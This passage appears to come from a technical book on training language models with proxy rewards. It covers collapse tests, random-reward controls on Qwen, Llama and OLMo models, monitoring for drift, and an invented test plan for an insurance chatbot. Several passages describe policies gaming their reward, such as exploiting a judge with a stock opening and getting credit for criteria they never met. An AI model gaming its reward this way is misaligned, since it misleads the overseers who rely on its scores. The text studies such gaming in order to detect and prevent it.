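The paper compared seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families, using settings chosen to speed up the collapse. The models collapsed at steps 14, 19, 22, 112, 128, 172 and 195. Those that collapsed later tended to gain more on AIME 2024 when trained with correct answers. According to the paper, the correlation was strong, and the collapse step predicted gains better than comparing accuracy in one attempt with accuracy in 256. But the paper gives no correlation coefficient, and with only seven models, the gap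 between the three early collapses and the four late ones could account for much of the pattern.

The seven test runs used 1.19 billion tokens, 82% fewer than the 6.66 billion used for full training. Token use is harder to predict for a model that doesn't collapse, such as the distilled DeepSeek model in the chapter on majority voting. He et al. say the test needs no correct answers, but their definition requires determining which rewards are correct.

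Model Collapse Step measures the model being trained. It can help a team choose a starting model and estimate how long that model can train on its own votes, but it can't show whether a proxy such as BLEU or an embedding model would make a good reward.

### The random-reward control

Even a successful trial run may not have succeeded because of the proxy. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on a series of increasingly useless rewards. Its accuracy on MATH-500 started at 49.4% and rose by these amounts:

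| Reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Majority answers from the starting model | 27.1 |
| Correct answer to a single training problem | 26.0 |
| Wrong answers only | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Rewarding majority answers produced 93% of the gain from rewarding correct ones, but rewarding answers by coin toss produced 74%. Compared with the coin-toss result rather than the untrained model, majority answers added 5.7 points and correct ones added 7.7. This subtraction is only a rough guide, because the gains may not be additive.

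The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models also improved when rewarded for wrong answers. The two OLMo2 models improved significantly only when rewarded for correct answers, and the Llama models gained little or got worse with the useless rewards. When Shao and colleagues repeated the *TTRL* majority-voting method on ten models, it worked on the Qwen models but often failed on the others.

Researchers still disagree about why rewarding answers at random helps. Shao and colleagues point to how often the model writes Python code while solving problems, even though it can't run the code. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did this in 65% of its answers, and it was right in 61% of those and 28% of the rest. Training on each useless reward they tested raised the share of answers with code to about 90% or more. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy from 49.4% to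 64.4% without training, but the same opening lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy from 36.8% to 15.2%.

In a 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues explain how random rewards could strengthen such a habit. GRPO stops increasing a token's probability once it has risen by a fixed proportion, often 20%. A token with a probability of 0.50 can therefore gain up to 0.10 in one update, but a token at 0.01 can gain only 0.002. Runs without this limit didn't improve consistently.

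Another explanation is contamination, where the model saw the test problems during pretraining. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each problem, could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of MATH-500, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a clean test, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Shao and colleagues found a similar pattern on AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the models. Rewarding correct answers had a clear advantage there, while the other rewards changed scores by −0.4 to 4.5 points.

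*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) disputes both explanations. It calculates that the limit's effect is too weak to teach the model anything useful. It also reports that random rewards improve Llama and QwQ models, which contamination of Qwen's data can't explain. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) treats random-reward training as a way to find out what a model can already do. If a prompt can already bring out useful behaviour, some random updates will happen to reinforce it.

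The evaluation may also inflate the gains. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a trained model should at least beat its starting version prompted with a few worked examples.

Whichever explanation is right, an improvement on one Qwen model is poor evidence that a proxy worked. This weakens many of the results in earlier chapters, particularly those on confidence and majority voting. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. Chang and colleagues' BLEU result is more convincing, because their random-reward control hardly improved the larger Qwen model.

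To run the control, a team trains a second copy of the policy with the same prompts, settings and number of steps, but with random rewards. Both versions need several runs, since random rewards can help or harm by chance. It is also worth including a copy rewarded only for correct formatting, a model from another family, and a test newer than both models.

### What no advance test can find

All these tests use answers from the starting policy or a short run, but a long run produces answers they don't cover. A scorer can become much less accurate as the answers change. In one case Gupta and Joshi describe, a checker without reference answers rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one. In a medical study, a weak judge credited the policy with meeting more criteria as training went on, but the share of newly credited criteria that the policy hadn't actually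 met rose from 39% to 65%.

A trial run can also look fine by chance. When researchers trained policies against one pass-or-fail judge on mathematics, five of ten runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers. If half of all runs collapse, a single trial run will look fine half the time, and three will all look fine one time in eight.

Monitoring should therefore include a second scorer with different weaknesses. Another language model is often not different enough. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that nine leading language-model judges together provide only about as much information as two independent ones. A program that checks facts or figures is a better complement to an embedding model, and human judgements of a small sample are better still.

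Length and entropy are easy to track, but they only show that something has changed. Training on confidence usually lowers entropy, whereas entropy rose sharply after step 15 in the majority-vote run of *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. An alarm should therefore trigger on a large change in either direction, and a person should then read some answers. Counting repeated openings also helps, since one policy that exploited a judge began 94% of its answers with "Thought Process:".

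Average accuracy can hide losses too. In a study of majority voting on three models, 21.6% of problems went from solved to unsolved and only 0.7% went from unsolved to solved, while average single-attempt accuracy stayed level or rose. The policies had become more consistent on problems they could already solve.

The decision to stop training should depend on true performance, not on how often the reward is correct. He and colleagues trained models to check their own solutions to arithmetic puzzles. Around step 200, the share of correct rewards dropped as the policy tried to exploit the checker, but it later recovered. True performance rose throughout, so stopping at the drop would have ended a run that was still improving.

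### Keeping one proxy out of training

Training on a proxy makes it a worse test of the result, because the policy learns to score well on it whether or not its answers improve. This is a reason to keep one good proxy out of the reward. But the policy then can't learn from that proxy, and may end up worse. Bayes' rule shows how to weigh these effects:

odds of a good policy after passing = odds before × P(pass if good) / P(pass if bad)

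Suppose half of a team's runs produce a good policy, and the held-out proxy passes 90% of good policies and 30% of bad ones. A policy that passes then has a 75% chance of being good. If the team trains on the proxy instead and every policy passes, the proxy no longer separates good policies from bad. Training on it is still the better choice if it raises the share of good policies to 80%, but not if it raises the share only to 67%.

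A held-out proxy also becomes a less reliable check the more it is used for selection. Choosing the best of 50 saved versions of a model by the proxy's score can exploit its errors, just as best-of-50 sampling can. If a run fails the check, repeating it with new random seeds until one passes has a similar effect, so it is better to look for the flaw in the reward.

### A test plan for an embedding reward

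Suppose an insurance company wants to train a 7-billion-parameter model to answer customers' questions. It has 4,000 questions with staff-written answers, and plans to use a reward equal to similarity to those answers minus similarity to an average text. All the results below are invented.

The team first samples two answers from its own model to each of 600 questions, and staff choose the better one:

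| Type of question | Embedding reward | Longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| How to make a claim | 72% | 61% |
| Whether something is covered | 64% | 58% |
| Amounts and deadlines | 52% | 54% |

The reward is useless for questions about amounts and deadlines, so the team scores those with a program that checks the figures instead. For the other two types of question, the team edits 100 staff answers to produce a correct rewording of each and a false copy that changes "is covered" to "is not covered". The false copy scores higher in 80 cases. The team then adds a model that detects contradictions and gives no reward to any answer that contradicts the reference. On a new set of edits, the false copy scores higher only 6 times.

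Next, the team samples 64 answers to each of 150 questions. A strong language model that agreed with staff on most of the 600 pairs judges the answers. Judged quality rises until n = 16 and then levels off. The team reads the top answers and finds that many repeat the customer's question in formal policy language. The judge didn't mark this down, but staff dislike it, so the team subtracts a small amount from the score for copied phrases.

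The trial runs last 100 steps. They compare the embedding reward, a random reward, and SFT on the staff answers, with two runs of each on two model families. The embedding reward has to beat both alternatives in blind comparisons by staff. If it only matches SFT, the company should use SFT, which is simpler and gives the policy no score to exploit.

During the full run, the team saves a version of the model every 25 steps. Staff compare its answers to 200 fresh questions with those of the best version from the trial runs, leaving out ties. The team stops the run if the new version wins fewer than 43% of comparisons at two checks in a row. If the two versions were equally good, the new one would still score that low about once in 40 checks, so stopping after one low score would end roughly 40% of harmless runs within 20 checks. Requiring two in a row reduces that to about 1%. The team would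 quickly catch a fall to a 35% win rate with this rule, but could miss a fall to 45% for a long time.

If the average length changes by more than a quarter, or more than a tenth of answers share an opening, staff read 30 answers, but neither change stops the run. The team also keeps 300 of the staff-answered questions out of every earlier step and uses them once, to decide whether the final version is good enough to release.
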